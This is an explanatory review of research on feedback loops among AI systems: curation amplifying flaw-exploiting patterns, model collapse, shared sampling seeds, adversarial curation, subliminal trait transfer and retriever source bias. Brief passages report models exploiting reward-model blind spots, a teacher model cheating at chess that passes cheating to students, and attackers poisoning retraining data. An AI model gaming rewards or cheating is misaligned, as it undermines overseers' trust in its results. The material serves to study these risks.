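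The mixture preserves variety, but its contents need not be good. Their large-K formula can be applied to two readers that each make half the choices and each have a different flaw, worth 2 points, that the other is indifferent to. If the two patterns that exploit these flaws start equally rare, each grows to half of all outputs, and ordinary text disappears. Adding a reader that lacks the flaw only slows the pattern that exploits it. If a flawed reader makes half the choices and an indifferent one makes the rest, the pattern's early growth factor falls from 7.4 to 4.2. To stop the pattern, the other readers have to penalize it often enough.

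Readers can also change in response to what they read. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) assumes that users' tastes drift toward whatever the model produces. With no fresh data, any single output can come to dominate if it starts far enough ahead in both frequency and user preference, and a larger K speeds this up. The paper is about human taste, but an AI reader would be in a similar position if its developers kept retraining it on text it had approved. The weak spot would not need to exist at the start, because a pattern could become common for some harmless reason and the reader could then learn to overvalue it.

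Wei and colleagues also prove that enough fresh data leads to the same outcome from any starting point. With moderately sharp preferences (a sharpness parameter of 1), their bound on how much one round can amplify a disturbance would guarantee this only if curated text made up less than about 0.7% of each round. The true threshold may be much higher.

Selection is harder to predict when models train on each other's output. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) analysed two models that each learn from real data, their own output and the other's. In an isolated loop, more curation always brings a model closer to its users' preferences, but when the models interact, extra curation of one can have a weaker effect or even move it further away in the long run. The proofs assume a smooth, bowl-shaped training objective, which real language models don't have, although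 the experiments gave similar results. A pattern's growth factor in a single loop therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will spread among several models, where the pull toward a reader's flaw may be weaker or stronger.

### Failures from volume alone

A flaw can also cause more failures as the reader handles more text, even if the failure rate stays the same. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures as the number of queries times the probability of failure on each. In an example from Schwarzer and Niekum's *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), one prompt in a hundred million makes a chatbot comply with a request it should refuse. A test on a million prompts will probably contain no such prompt, while ten billion prompts in real use will contain about a hundred.

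The chance of at least one failure among n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is now the failure rate per input. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses this formula to predict risk on queries nobody has tried yet. In the chatbot example, the million-prompt test would have only a 1% chance of including a bad prompt.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a way to estimate such failures before they happen. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so even a prompt that looks safe has a small probability of producing the bad behaviour. They measured this probability for each prompt in a test set, took the ten highest values and extended their trend to larger numbers of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor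 of ten of the true value.

The method assumes that real use draws on the same mix of prompts as the test. Schwarzer and Niekum tried it on toxic prompts from real users, and for all eleven models they tested, it underestimated the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. This can happen when the test set lacks a rare type of prompt, since the trend among common prompts may carry no information about the rare type.

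Selection violates the same assumption more systematically, because it shifts the mix toward outputs that cause failures. If a reader receives a million outputs per round, the pattern from the worked example causes about 100 failures in every round with volume alone. With large-K selection, it causes about 100 in the first round, then about 740, 5,400, 39,000, 230,000 and 690,000 in the next five. Selection raises the failure rate, which volume alone does not, though a change in the mix of writers can raise it too.

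Jones and colleagues also caution that the opposite method, deliberately searching for bad inputs, can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice. This objection is fair if each input arrives independently of the reader's past responses. But where inputs that survive selection are copied, a rare input needs to appear only once or a few times to start spreading.

### What selection cannot reach

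However, selection alone will never produce a text that the original model could not write, even if that text would earn a perfect score. H multiplies a share that already exists, and zero times any growth factor is zero. Ferbach and colleagues prove that a model repeatedly retrained only on its own curated output converges to the highest-scoring part of the distribution it started with, and they saw the same narrowing when they retrained an image generator this way.

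In practice, selection can also miss patterns that a model could write but rarely does, because each round has a finite number of outputs, while the theory assumes infinitely many. A round of 1,000 outputs has only about a 10% chance of containing a pattern that occurs once in 10,000. A pattern that does appear can still be lost to random drift while it is rare, especially if selection for it is weak. Suppose a pattern appears once, and the number of copies each occurrence leaves in the next round follows a Poisson distribution with the growth factor as its mean. With a growth factor of 1.76, the pattern has about a 28% chance of eventually dying out. With a growth factor of 7.4, the chance is below 0.1%.

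Selection can't find some weak spots. Suppose a reader fails only on one exact string of 40 arbitrary characters. With 95 printable characters, there are about 10⁷⁹ such strings, so no amount of ordinary writing will produce the right one.

Real writers and models paraphrase, combine and make mistakes when they copy, and these small changes give selection variants that the starting distribution hardly contained. How much this helps depends on whether the intermediate steps also raise the score. Suppose three separate changes together trigger a flaw, and each appears in one output in a thousand. If only the full combination raises the score, all three must first appear in the same output by chance, which happens once in a billion outputs. If each change raises the score a little by itself, the first can spread through the whole pool before the second appears, so no step depends on an event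 rarer than one in a thousand.

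## Training on text that earlier models wrote

A model trained on older models' text learns the patterns in that text, including its mistakes. Selection happens only if a person or program first chooses which texts to keep. Much of the early research studied models that learn from everything their predecessors wrote, without this filtering.

### How rare text disappears

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) describes model collapse, a process in which each generation of models can spoil the next generation's training data with its output. At first the models lose rare cases. Later their output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data.

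Sampling alone can make rare topics disappear. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a certain rare disease, and a model learns that frequency perfectly. If it writes 1,000 documents for its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. A successor trained only on those documents will never mention it, and neither will later models trained the same way.

Fitting errors add to the damage. A single bell curve fitted to data with two separate peaks puts much of its probability in the gap between them, so the next model trains on many examples of a kind that was rare in the original data. The training procedure can also cause errors by favoring some solutions over others, no matter how much data it gets.

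Shumailov and colleagues tested the process on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it further on Wikipedia text, then had it read each block of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and write the next 64. They trained the next generation on this output, which was as large as the original dataset. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. Training on the Wikipedia text lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. In later generations trained without any of the original text, it rose by 20 to 28 points.

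In another setup, which kept a random 10% of the original text in every generation, the loss was minor. That setup also made twice as many passes over the data, so the original text may not be the only reason the loss was smaller. In both setups, the models generated text with beam search, which looks for the most likely continuation and would make the text somewhat less varied even if sampling lost nothing.

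### Replacing old data or adding to it

New web pages mostly add to old ones rather than replace them. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new set of the same size for the next round of training. Error on the original kind of story rose with each round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when they were added to all the earlier stories.

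Adding stories also gives each model more data, so the researchers ran a control in which the training set grew just as fast but contained only the latest model's stories. Performance still declined, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so even the "real" data in this test came from AI.

A model of molecule shapes gave similar results over eight rounds. In a model of faces, error still rose slowly when data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared.

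Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a result for linear regression, where each round fits a line to noisy labels that the previous fit produced. If new data replace the old, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the data accumulate, the error added in round i shrinks as 1/i², because the newest data are a shrinking share of the dataset. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the total error stays bounded however many rounds there are.

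*Position* (2025), a paper on what "model collapse" means, points out that this holds even though the share of real data falls toward zero. It also quotes researchers who believe that collapse generally persists unless the synthetic share shrinks to almost nothing. The disagreement is partly about what counts as collapse. In their proof, Gerstgrasser and colleagues count only error that grows without limit. A model that levels off somewhat worse than one trained on real data has not collapsed by that definition, but could have by a stricter one.

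Reviewing the text before training on it doesn't necessarily help. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) followed four families of code-writing models through five rounds of training on their own code, filtered by either the model itself or an outside check. All four fell below their starting level on two programming benchmarks. The reviews affected how far performance fell, and no review policy was consistently best.

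### Why collapse is drift

Suppose a pattern that triggers some reader's weak spot appears in one text in 10,000. If models learn frequencies perfectly and nobody curates the output, the expected share in the next generation is still one in 10,000. Shumailov and colleagues show that a closed loop of this kind ends with every text the same, and that each text's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share. The pattern therefore has one chance in 10,000 of ending up in every text, whether or not it fools a reader. With strong selection, as in the earlier worked example, the same pattern reached more than 99.9% of texts within ten rounds.

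*Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) compares collapse to the Wright–Fisher model in genetics, in which gene variants spread or die out through random sampling, without selection or mutation. In that model, the chance that two random members of a population differ falls by a fraction 1/M each generation, where M is the population size. A pool of a million texts would need about 690,000 generations to lose half its variety this way, although its rarest items would disappear much sooner.

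A training procedure may produce fitting error in the same direction every time, so the error isn't purely random. The direction depends on what the model learns easily, not on what a search engine or an AI judge rewards.

Collapse can still create weak spots. A screening model trained on text without rare cases will probably handle those cases badly when people submit them. But AI-written text will also contain fewer of them, so collapse doesn't supply the inputs that would trigger the new weak spot.

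### Noise that repeats

Sampling error accumulates too slowly to easily explain why some experiments report repeated phrases within ten generations. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) traced one cause to the random numbers used to generate the text.

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and software then picks one at random. vLLM, a common program for running models, draws a random number for each possible token and picks the token with the highest ratio of probability to draw, so a smaller draw makes a token more likely to be picked. A starting number called a seed determines the draws, so reusing the seed repeats them. If a user sets one seed for a whole batch, every text in the batch gets the same draws at the same positions, and so do texts from the next generation of models if the seed never changes.

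In Liu and Han's simplified model, a token with probability p and draw x wins with probability e^(−x(1−p)/p). Suppose p = 10% and x = 0.05. About one token in twenty receives a draw that small or smaller. The token then wins in 64% of the texts. If training moves its probability halfway to its share of wins, the probability rises to 37%, and then to 64% and 81% over the next two generations if the draw stays the same. With a new draw each generation, gains and losses would cancel on average.

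In the experiments, each model continued 4,200 Wikipedia openings, and a fresh copy of it trained on 2,100 of the continuations. The table shows the percentage of four-word sequences that were unique after three generations, for two models that both started at 98% or more.

| Seeds | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|
| One for the whole batch, the same every generation | 15% | 5% |
| One for the whole batch, new every generation | 96% | 98% |
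| One per text, the same every generation | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| One per text, new every generation | 99.9% | 100% |

Variety collapsed only when the texts shared the same random draws and every generation reused those draws. In StableLM-2-1.6B, every text ended up containing the same string of capitalized words, which appeared in none of the prompts. By then the model had learned the phrase, and 46% of the texts opened with it even when each text had its own seed.

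No reader is involved in this repeated push. In the swap test described earlier, replacing the seed would remove the phrase's advantage, but replacing the search engine or judge would not affect it. The favored phrase could trigger a reader's weak spot only by chance.

Liu and Han used models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, mostly with one run per setting. The effect did not appear when they made the sampling less random. When each text had its own seed, five of the eight models changed slowly, as the theory of accumulating error predicts, while three became incoherent for other reasons. Liu and Han also found one published collapse experiment whose data contain the kind of duplicates a shared seed produces. It is not known how many other reports of fast collapse have the same cause.

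### When something does the choosing

Ferbach and colleagues, whose curation formulas the previous section used, also ran the loop on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and ships. In each of ten rounds, an image generator produced 50,000 pictures, and a classifier sorted them into the classes. A selection rule kept 2,500, favoring those the classifier sorted with the highest confidence. The generator then trained on those 2,500.

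Although the rule didn't mention any particular class, the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class shares grew steadily more unequal as average confidence rose. Drift could also make the shares unequal. With 2,500 pictures per round, chance alone would typically move a class that starts at 10% by about two percentage points over ten rounds, in a direction that varies from run to run. Ferbach and colleagues saw little variation between three independent runs, which suggests that the classifier shifted the shares in the same direction in all of them. When real pictures made up two thirds of each round, the shares stayed nearly equal, although average confidence still rose before leveling off.

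Selection therefore amplified an unintended effect of the classifier's scoring. But the researchers measured class shares and confidence, not mistakes, so their result doesn't establish that the loop found pictures that fooled the classifier.

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) examines repeated preference training, in which a model's answers become data for retraining the reward model that scores them. The standard method does not account for how current answers affect later scores. Under this method, the model came to exploit the reward model's blind spots with poor answers that scored well, and feedback on those answers reinforced the errors behind their high scores. A modified training objective that accounts for this effect prevented the problem in simple environments and with Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model.

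An adversary can also influence which outputs a model is retrained on. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, imagined a company that pays people to pick bad outputs on a rival's platform. In their CIFAR-10 simulation, ordinary users preferred the classes in a fixed order, with airplanes first, and the attacker could reverse 20% of the comparisons between pairs of pictures. The model still produced a reasonable number of airplanes and cars when the reversals were random, but it produced mostly the least popular classes when an algorithm picked which comparisons to reverse.

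Their theory attributes the difference to how the malicious preferences correlate with those of ordinary users. The model still moves toward what users like if the correlation is positive, but may move away if it is negative. The algorithm searches for reversals that make the correlation as negative as possible while keeping the false preferences close enough to the real ones to escape notice.

Adding some real pictures only partly fixed this. It moved the class shares back toward those of the original dataset, where all ten classes are equally common, but the real pictures carried no information about which classes users liked, and every round added new malicious choices. The mathematics shows that, with a negative correlation, users have no guarantee of doing better than they would with the original data, but it doesn't prove that adding real data must fail.

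This is less discouraging for weak spots. A developer who only wants to keep a harmful pattern rare would be satisfied if the pattern returned to its natural rate, whereas a company that wants to match its users' tastes needs more than the original distribution.

Real data worked better in an experiment by Wei and colleagues, whose theory of changing tastes was discussed earlier. They also simulated their users, as a list of ten preferences. When training used only curated pictures, an initial preference for airplanes raised their share from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, and an initial preference for cats made cats dominate instead. With 90% real pictures, the classes stayed nearly equal from either start, although their proof guarantees this only when the share of curated pictures is far below 10%.

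The choice of real data also matters. Wei and colleagues set a target of at least 8% for each of four classes that the users neglected. A specially chosen mix of real pictures met the target when it made up a third of each round, while an even mix fell short when it made up half.

### Models that train on one another

On the web, a model learns from many other models' text as well as its own. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, represent this as a network of arrows between models. Each arrow's weight is the share of one model's synthetic data that comes from another. The theory covers uncurated data and assumes that the network has a state that further retraining leaves unchanged, and that each model's training objective is smoothly curved near that state.

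Each model's amplification factor measures how much its retraining magnifies a small disturbance in the synthetic data it receives. The product of these factors and the arrow weights around a closed loop of models shows whether the disturbance can return larger than it began. If two models take all their synthetic data from each other and have factors of 1.2 and 0.7, the product is 0.84 and the disturbance dies out. If the product reaches 1 in any loop, the proof no longer guarantees stability, even if the products in all the other loops are well below 1.

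Models that share data also become more alike. Suppose half of each model's training data is synthetic, drawn equally from all the models, and each model fits its data perfectly. By the paper's formula, the variance between the models' outputs then falls to a quarter of the variance between their real datasets.

The experiments used four image generators on CIFAR-10 and some simpler artificial data. More synthetic data lowered picture quality, and more or stronger connections generally made the models become similar faster. Short loops seemed to limit the damage with pictures but could speed it up with the artificial data.

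Models that write alike might also share weak spots when processing text. A pattern that spread by exploiting a weak spot in one model would then work on the others, leaving fewer unaffected models to slow it down. This is still a guess, because Wei, Zhang and Zhang compared the models' outputs, not their errors.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Models can acquire the same fault more directly through subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment, in which researchers tell a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and then have it continue lists of numbers. A student model trained on those lists, which never mention cats, sometimes names cats as its favorite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model.

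Their explanation, summarized in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), depends on the teacher and student starting with the same weights. Whatever gives the teacher its preference for cats also slightly changes the numbers it writes. Training the student to imitate those numbers then moves its weights in roughly the same direction as the teacher's, so it also picks up the preference for cats. The paper that describes the experiment attributes the effect, as its title indicates, to LoRA, a lightweight training method that adjusts small add-on matrices instead of all the weights. But Tang and colleagues also produced the effect without LoRA.

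In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt included a female name, a behavior closer to a weak spot than a love of cats is. They then trained students with the same base model on the teacher's number lists, which contained neither names nor French. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none of the others. In another test, students of a teacher that cheated at a chess task tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

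In both tests, however, the students trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which reveal much more than a web page does. When a student trained only on the finished number lists, the French habit peaked at 17% and fell to 8.5% by the end of training, even with 50 times as much data.

Transfer between different base models is much weaker. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen model to count letters. Training a Qwen student on that model's answers to unrelated questions raised the student's counting accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%, but a similar experiment produced no improvement in Nemotron, a model from another family. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) used a million number lists from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. After training on the lists, a Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student went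 from never naming them to naming them in a few percent.

Tang and colleagues found that, among students that favored the teacher's animal more than any control did, the animal's probability rose by a median of 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and by 2.5 points when their architectures differed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a reason for the difference: a trait corresponds to a direction in a model's internal activity, and parts of that direction are specific to each model.

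Ordinary prose may carry traits further than numbers do. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites an experiment in which a trait crossed model families through natural language, although the meaning of prose can also hint at a trait in ways that a filter misses. Filtering out only number lists would not prevent transfer, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that code, worked mathematics and random tokens carry traits too. It also found that related traits shift along with the intended one. Traits can also affect images. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used a student as the part of an image generator that interprets prompts, and the generator drew the student's favorite animal more often.

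Subliminal learning could therefore give several models the same weak spot, most plausibly when they share a base model. Such models probably already share many weak spots because they started from the same weights, but subliminal learning could add to these by passing on a fault that one model acquired later. In these experiments, researchers planted the traits deliberately and did not test whether an accidental fault, such as a judge model's tendency to overrate a stock phrase, spreads in the same way.

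The traits also tend to weaken as they pass from model to model. In the French experiment, the teachers used French on 95.5% of prompts with female names, about four times as often as their students. If the rate fell by the same factor again, the next generation would use French on about 6%. At that pace, an accidental fault should fade unless something selects for it. A developer could unknowingly do so by training several students and keeping the one that scores best with a flawed judge.

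## Search systems that rank and retrieve AI-written pages

On the web, AI text can pass from one model to another without any retraining. Suppose a shoe company has a chatbot write a page about running shoes. A search tool's ranker, the program that scores how well pages match a question, places the page near the top. An answering model reads it with the other top results and writes a reply. A blogger turns that reply into a new page, which the ranker will also score.

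In this loop, the ranker determines which pages the answering model sees, and the answering model determines which of their claims reach the next page. Researchers have studied source bias more than any other possible weak spot in the loop. Source bias is the tendency of a search or ranking model to place AI-written text above human-written text of similar meaning.

### How a neural ranker scores a page

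Older search methods mostly count the words a page shares with the query. BM25, a standard formula of this kind, gives rare words more weight. A page about sneakers may score zero on a query about running shoes.

A neural retriever turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. It scores a page by multiplying each number in the question's list by the number in the same position in the page's list, then adding up the results. This calculation is called a dot product. If the lists had only two numbers, one for topic and one for polished wording, a question with the list (2, 1) would give a human-written page with (3, 0) a score of 6. An AI rewrite with (3, 1) would score 7 and rank higher, although it is no more relevant. Real embeddings often have 768 numbers, and none of them has such a clear meaning.

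Many systems add a second stage, in which a slower model reads the question together with each of the top pages and then reorders those pages.

Retrievers usually learn from examples that each contain a question, a passage that somebody marked as relevant, and other passages that nobody marked. Training raises the score of the marked passage relative to the others. The most common source of these examples is MS MARCO, a collection of search questions and 8.8 million passages. Any feature that tends to separate marked passages from unmarked ones can affect the score, even if it has nothing to do with relevance.

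### Three explanations of source bias

To measure source bias, researchers have a language model rewrite each human-written passage without changing its meaning. They put both versions in one collection and check which ranks higher.

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Perplexity-Trap* that retrievers favour text with low perplexity, or predictable wording, which is typical of AI writing. They had Llama 2 rewrite passages at several settings of temperature, which controls how random the wording is. Lower temperatures produced more predictable text, and a retriever called ANCE scored it higher. Across temperatures, the correlation between average perplexity and average score was below −0.8 in all three test collections.

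They also estimated how much perplexity changes a retriever's score, using the passage's author (human or AI) to isolate the effect. Of 18 estimates for different retrievers and collections, ten were negative and statistically significant. But with only two kinds of author, the method amounts to dividing the average gap in score by the average gap in perplexity. If AI rewrites also differ in length or layout, and those differences raise retrievers' scores, the estimate will count that increase as an effect of perplexity.

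Xion and Nejdl (2026) tested this explanation more directly in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* and found evidence against it. They measured how often the version of a passage that was more predictable to the retriever itself also got the higher score. If perplexity drove the bias, this should happen well over half the time. It happened about half the time or less, and only 42.2% of the time for the retriever Contriever on a collection of scientific claims.

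Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, trace retrievers' bias towards AI text to the relevance labels used in training. In the MS MARCO dataset, passages labelled relevant are more predictable than the rest and contain slightly rarer words. AI rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways. A retriever that learns to favour these traits will therefore favour AI text too, even if its training data contained none.

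Researchers tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections. The five trained mainly on relevance labels favoured AI text on every collection, although nine of those 70 results were too weak to rule out chance. The other eight had mixed preferences. Training three of these eight on MS MARCO moved all three toward AI text on average. Lengthening the AI passages, which had often been shorter than the originals, did not reverse the preference.

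Predictability may still play a small part. Huang and colleagues found correlations of only −0.02 to −0.03 between perplexity and score across 57.6 million pairs of questions and passages. They treat perplexity and word rarity only as examples of the surface features involved.

Xion and Nejdl emphasize the training corpus. They tested four retrievers before and after different kinds of training. The table shows how often Contriever ranked each version of the right passage first for the 7,830 test questions in the NQ320K collection.

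| Contriever's training | Human version first | AI version first | Preference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled text only | 23.5% | 19.6% | +17.7 |
| Then MS MARCO | 25.9% | 32.5% | −22.6 |
| Then NQ320K, human originals | 41.7% | 14.6% | +96.4 |
| Then NQ320K, AI rewrites | 22.1% | 36.7% | −49.7 |

The preference score is the gap between the two percentages divided by their average, times 100. It ranges from +200, when only human versions come first, to −200, when only AI versions do. The formula printed in the paper divides by the sum, which would halve the scores, but the reported values match division by the average. When the top five results are counted instead of only the first, switching from human to AI training text changes the score less, from +33.4 to −15.0.

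Training on AI text changed which version of the right passage Contriever ranked first, but did not make it less accurate. It ranked one of the two versions first for 58.8% of questions, compared with 56.3% after training on human text. The other three retrievers also shifted toward ranking AI text higher when they trained on rewrites instead of originals, though one still ranked human text higher on NQ320K. Llama 2 wrote both the training and test rewrites, so the retrievers may have learned to rank that model's style higher, rather than AI text in general.

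MS MARCO's passages are human-written, yet the retrievers trained on it favoured AI text in seven of eight tests. Huang and colleagues' account of its relevance labels could explain this preference. But in three of the eight tests, the retrievers had already favoured AI text before this training, which weakened or reversed the preference. And training on the human-written version of NQ320K, which also has relevance labels, left all four retrievers favouring human text. Xion and Nejdl say they cannot yet explain why human-written collections differ in this way.

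Source bias is a weak spot in a limited sense. The retriever responds to something other than relevance, but the user gets the same information because the human and AI versions mean the same thing. The bias would cause harm if it ranked a worse AI page above a better human one, which these tests were not designed to measure. If AI text makes up more of the data that developers use for training, new retrievers will probably favour it more strongly, and publishers will have more reason to produce it.

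### Repairs

To reduce retrievers' preference for AI text, Wang and colleagues estimate how strongly perplexity affects a retriever's scores, using only 128 training samples, and subtract that effect when the retriever ranks pages. On a general web-search test, this moved one retriever's preference score from −49 to −10, where negative scores indicate a preference for AI text. The correction can overshoot. The retriever ANCE went from −21 to +35, so it ended up favoring human text more strongly than it had favored AI text. Accuracy usually fell by less than two percentage points, but a retriever based on the older language model BERT lost nearly eight points on medical questions.

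Huang and colleagues replaced the unmarked passages in a retriever's training data with passages marked as relevant to other questions. The passages being compared then look alike, which makes the shortcut less useful. They measured preference on a scale from −1, when AI text fills the top five places, to +1, when human text does. The average was −0.023 with this method and −0.097 with the standard one. The new method also made the retrievers less accurate, because they were no longer trained on unmarked passages that closely resemble the right answer.

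Their other repair needs no retraining. AI rewrites shift the embedding in a fairly consistent direction, which partly matches the direction from unmarked to marked passages. If n is a vector of length 1 in the AI direction, the repair replaces each passage's embedding v with v − ⟨v, n⟩n, which removes the part of v that lies along n. In the example with two numbers, this would turn the AI page's (3, 1) into (3, 0) and give it the same score as the human page. Across five retrievers, the repair removed between a third and nine tenths of the average preference. It also worked on most rewrites by a Qwen model, although the researchers had estimated the direction from rewrites by Llama 2.

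### Where source bias does not appear

Some larger models show no such preference. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, a Google DeepMind study, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the documents in 4,000 question-document pairs. Gemini 1.5 Pro then rated the relevance of both versions and gave slightly more low ratings to the rewrites. RankT5, a ranker trained on labelled examples, gave most pairs nearly the same score before and after rewriting. The few scores that changed rose about as often as they fell.

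These models process the question and the document together, whereas the retrievers in the source-bias studies compute a separate embedding for each and compare the two. That difference might explain the conflicting results, but Balog and colleagues did not test this. RankT5's result suggests that learning from relevance labels is not always enough to produce the bias.

AI judges strongly favoured AI rankers in one study. On one test, an ideal ranking built from human relevance ratings scored 0.892 out of 1 by those ratings, while the best AI ranker scored 0.747. Gemini 1.5 Pro reversed the order, giving the ideal ranking 0.864 and the AI ranker 0.947. This could happen because the ranker and the judge share faults. If both overrate the same documents, the judge counts the ranker's mistakes as successes, and a developer who relies on that judge could make the ranker worse without noticing.

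Evidence from live search is mixed. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reported Graphite's finding that humans had written 86% of the articles ranking in Google Search and 82% of those that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited. AI was writing about half of new articles by then, so a strong source bias should have produced much larger shares of AI-written articles. However, live search engines weigh many signals besides the text, and many highly ranked pages predate ChatGPT. A later Graphite study classified 42.7% of ChatGPT's references in June 2026 as AI-written or mixed. That study used a different detector and its own set of questions, so the two results do not establish a trend.

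### When AI pages fill the results

AI pages can also crowd out human ones because they are well suited to search. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, define retrieval collapse as a two-stage process in which AI pages first dominate the results and reduce the variety of sources, and then low-quality or hostile pages get in.

The researchers collected ten web pages through Google for each of 1,000 MS MARCO questions. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, then wrote 20 more pages per question by combining some of the originals, with instructions to act as a search-optimization specialist and include distinctive keywords. The researchers added one AI page per question in each of 20 rounds, raising the AI share of each pool from zero to 67%. They ranked each pool with BM25 and, separately, with GPT-5-nano, which also answered the questions from the top ten pages.

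In a separate hostile condition, the added pages were first written as clickbait, and a second prompt then replaced facts with plausible errors. The table shows the AI pages' share of the top ten results.

| AI share of pool | Optimized pages, BM25 | Optimized pages, GPT-5-nano | Hostile pages, BM25 | Hostile pages, GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 43% | 45% | 14% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% | 24% | 0.01% |
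| 67% | 81% | 80% | 19% | 0.09% |

The optimized pages took more than their share of the top ten, but answer accuracy barely changed. It went from 68.2% to 67.7% with BM25 as the ranker, and from 68.4% to 70.2% with GPT-5-nano. A larger model judged 66.8% of the optimized pages correct, compared with 51.7% of the originals, so a good ranker should have preferred them. BM25, which only counts words, favoured them about as much as GPT-5-nano did, probably because of their keywords. The experiment shows AI pages displacing human ones and reducing variety, but it doesn't show them exploiting a weak spot. There was also no feedback loop, because GPT-5-nano wrote every optimized page from the original web pages, not from earlier answers.

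Hostile pages made up a far smaller share of the search results than of the pool being searched. GPT-5-nano kept nearly all of them out, while BM25, which cannot check facts, let in up to a quarter. The answering model almost never cited those that got through. With BM25, accuracy fell from 68.2% to 65.6%, which Yu and colleagues take as evidence of harm. But chance could account for much of that drop, because accuracy also varied between 66.6% and 69.0% with GPT-5-nano as the ranker, when the answering model had almost no hostile pages to read.

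### When a model retrieves its own answers

In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) fed a model's output back to it as references. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering with the help of retrieved documents. They gave a model a question and a set of real web pages as references, and collected ten answers. The model then expanded one or more of those answers into online articles, which became references in the next round.

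The experiment had three versions. Replace All swaps every reference for a new article after each round, and Replace One swaps a single reference per round. Search, the most realistic version, adds one article per round to a pool and uses a search tool to pick the ten most relevant passages from that pool.

The definition of collapse depends on the type of question. For questions that ask for a list, such as who the best Twitch streamers are, a round has collapsed if all ten answers name exactly the same items. For open-ended questions, such as how to improve a personal brand, GPT-5.2 compares ten pairs of answers, and a round has collapsed if the two answers in every pair are paraphrases of each other. The table shows how many questions had collapsed by the end.

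| Simulation | Model | List questions | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | GPT-5.2 Chat | 88% | 91% |
| Replace One | GPT-5.2 Chat | 88% | 95% |
| Replace One | Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 69% |
| Replace One | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92% | 98% |
| Search | GPT-5.2 Chat | 77% | 75% |
| Search | GPT-5.2 | 74% | 83% |

Of 1,528 simulations, 1,216 (79.6%) ended in collapse. Some questions met the definition of collapse from the start, including 2 to 7% of the list questions and 7 to 32% of the open-ended ones. In a control without self-written articles, the answers did not collapse.

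Much of this looks like drift. Nine runs of the question about streamers ended with different sets of names. In a run about the best video games of all time, all ten first-round answers named Half-Life, but by the end none did. Items mentioned in more of the first-round answers were more likely to survive, as would happen if each new article were a random draw from the model's answers.

The answers converged faster than drift alone would explain. After one round of Replace One, a single self-written article made up only 10 to 20% of the references, yet 23% of the list questions had already collapsed. In that round, self-written articles had a citation rate of 38.9%, compared with 9.4% for AI-written web pages and 7.4% for human-written ones. GPT-5.2 rated the self-written articles higher for directness and relevance, but this does not fully explain the gap. Among references with top marks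 for directness, organization and relevance, the citation rate was still 38.2% for self-written articles and 13.3% for the original pages.

Druck and Smith suspect that models favour their own answers. Another possibility is that each article summarises the other references, so a model can cite it for claims that would otherwise need several sources. Druck and Smith suggest testing whether one model also cites another's articles too often, which would help distinguish these explanations.

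If a model treats repetition of its own answer as independent support, it has a weak spot that ordinary publishing could trigger without an attacker. In these simulations, the model favoured its own articles over other pages, while chance largely determined what the articles contained. The study measured sameness rather than error, and most of its questions have no single right answer.

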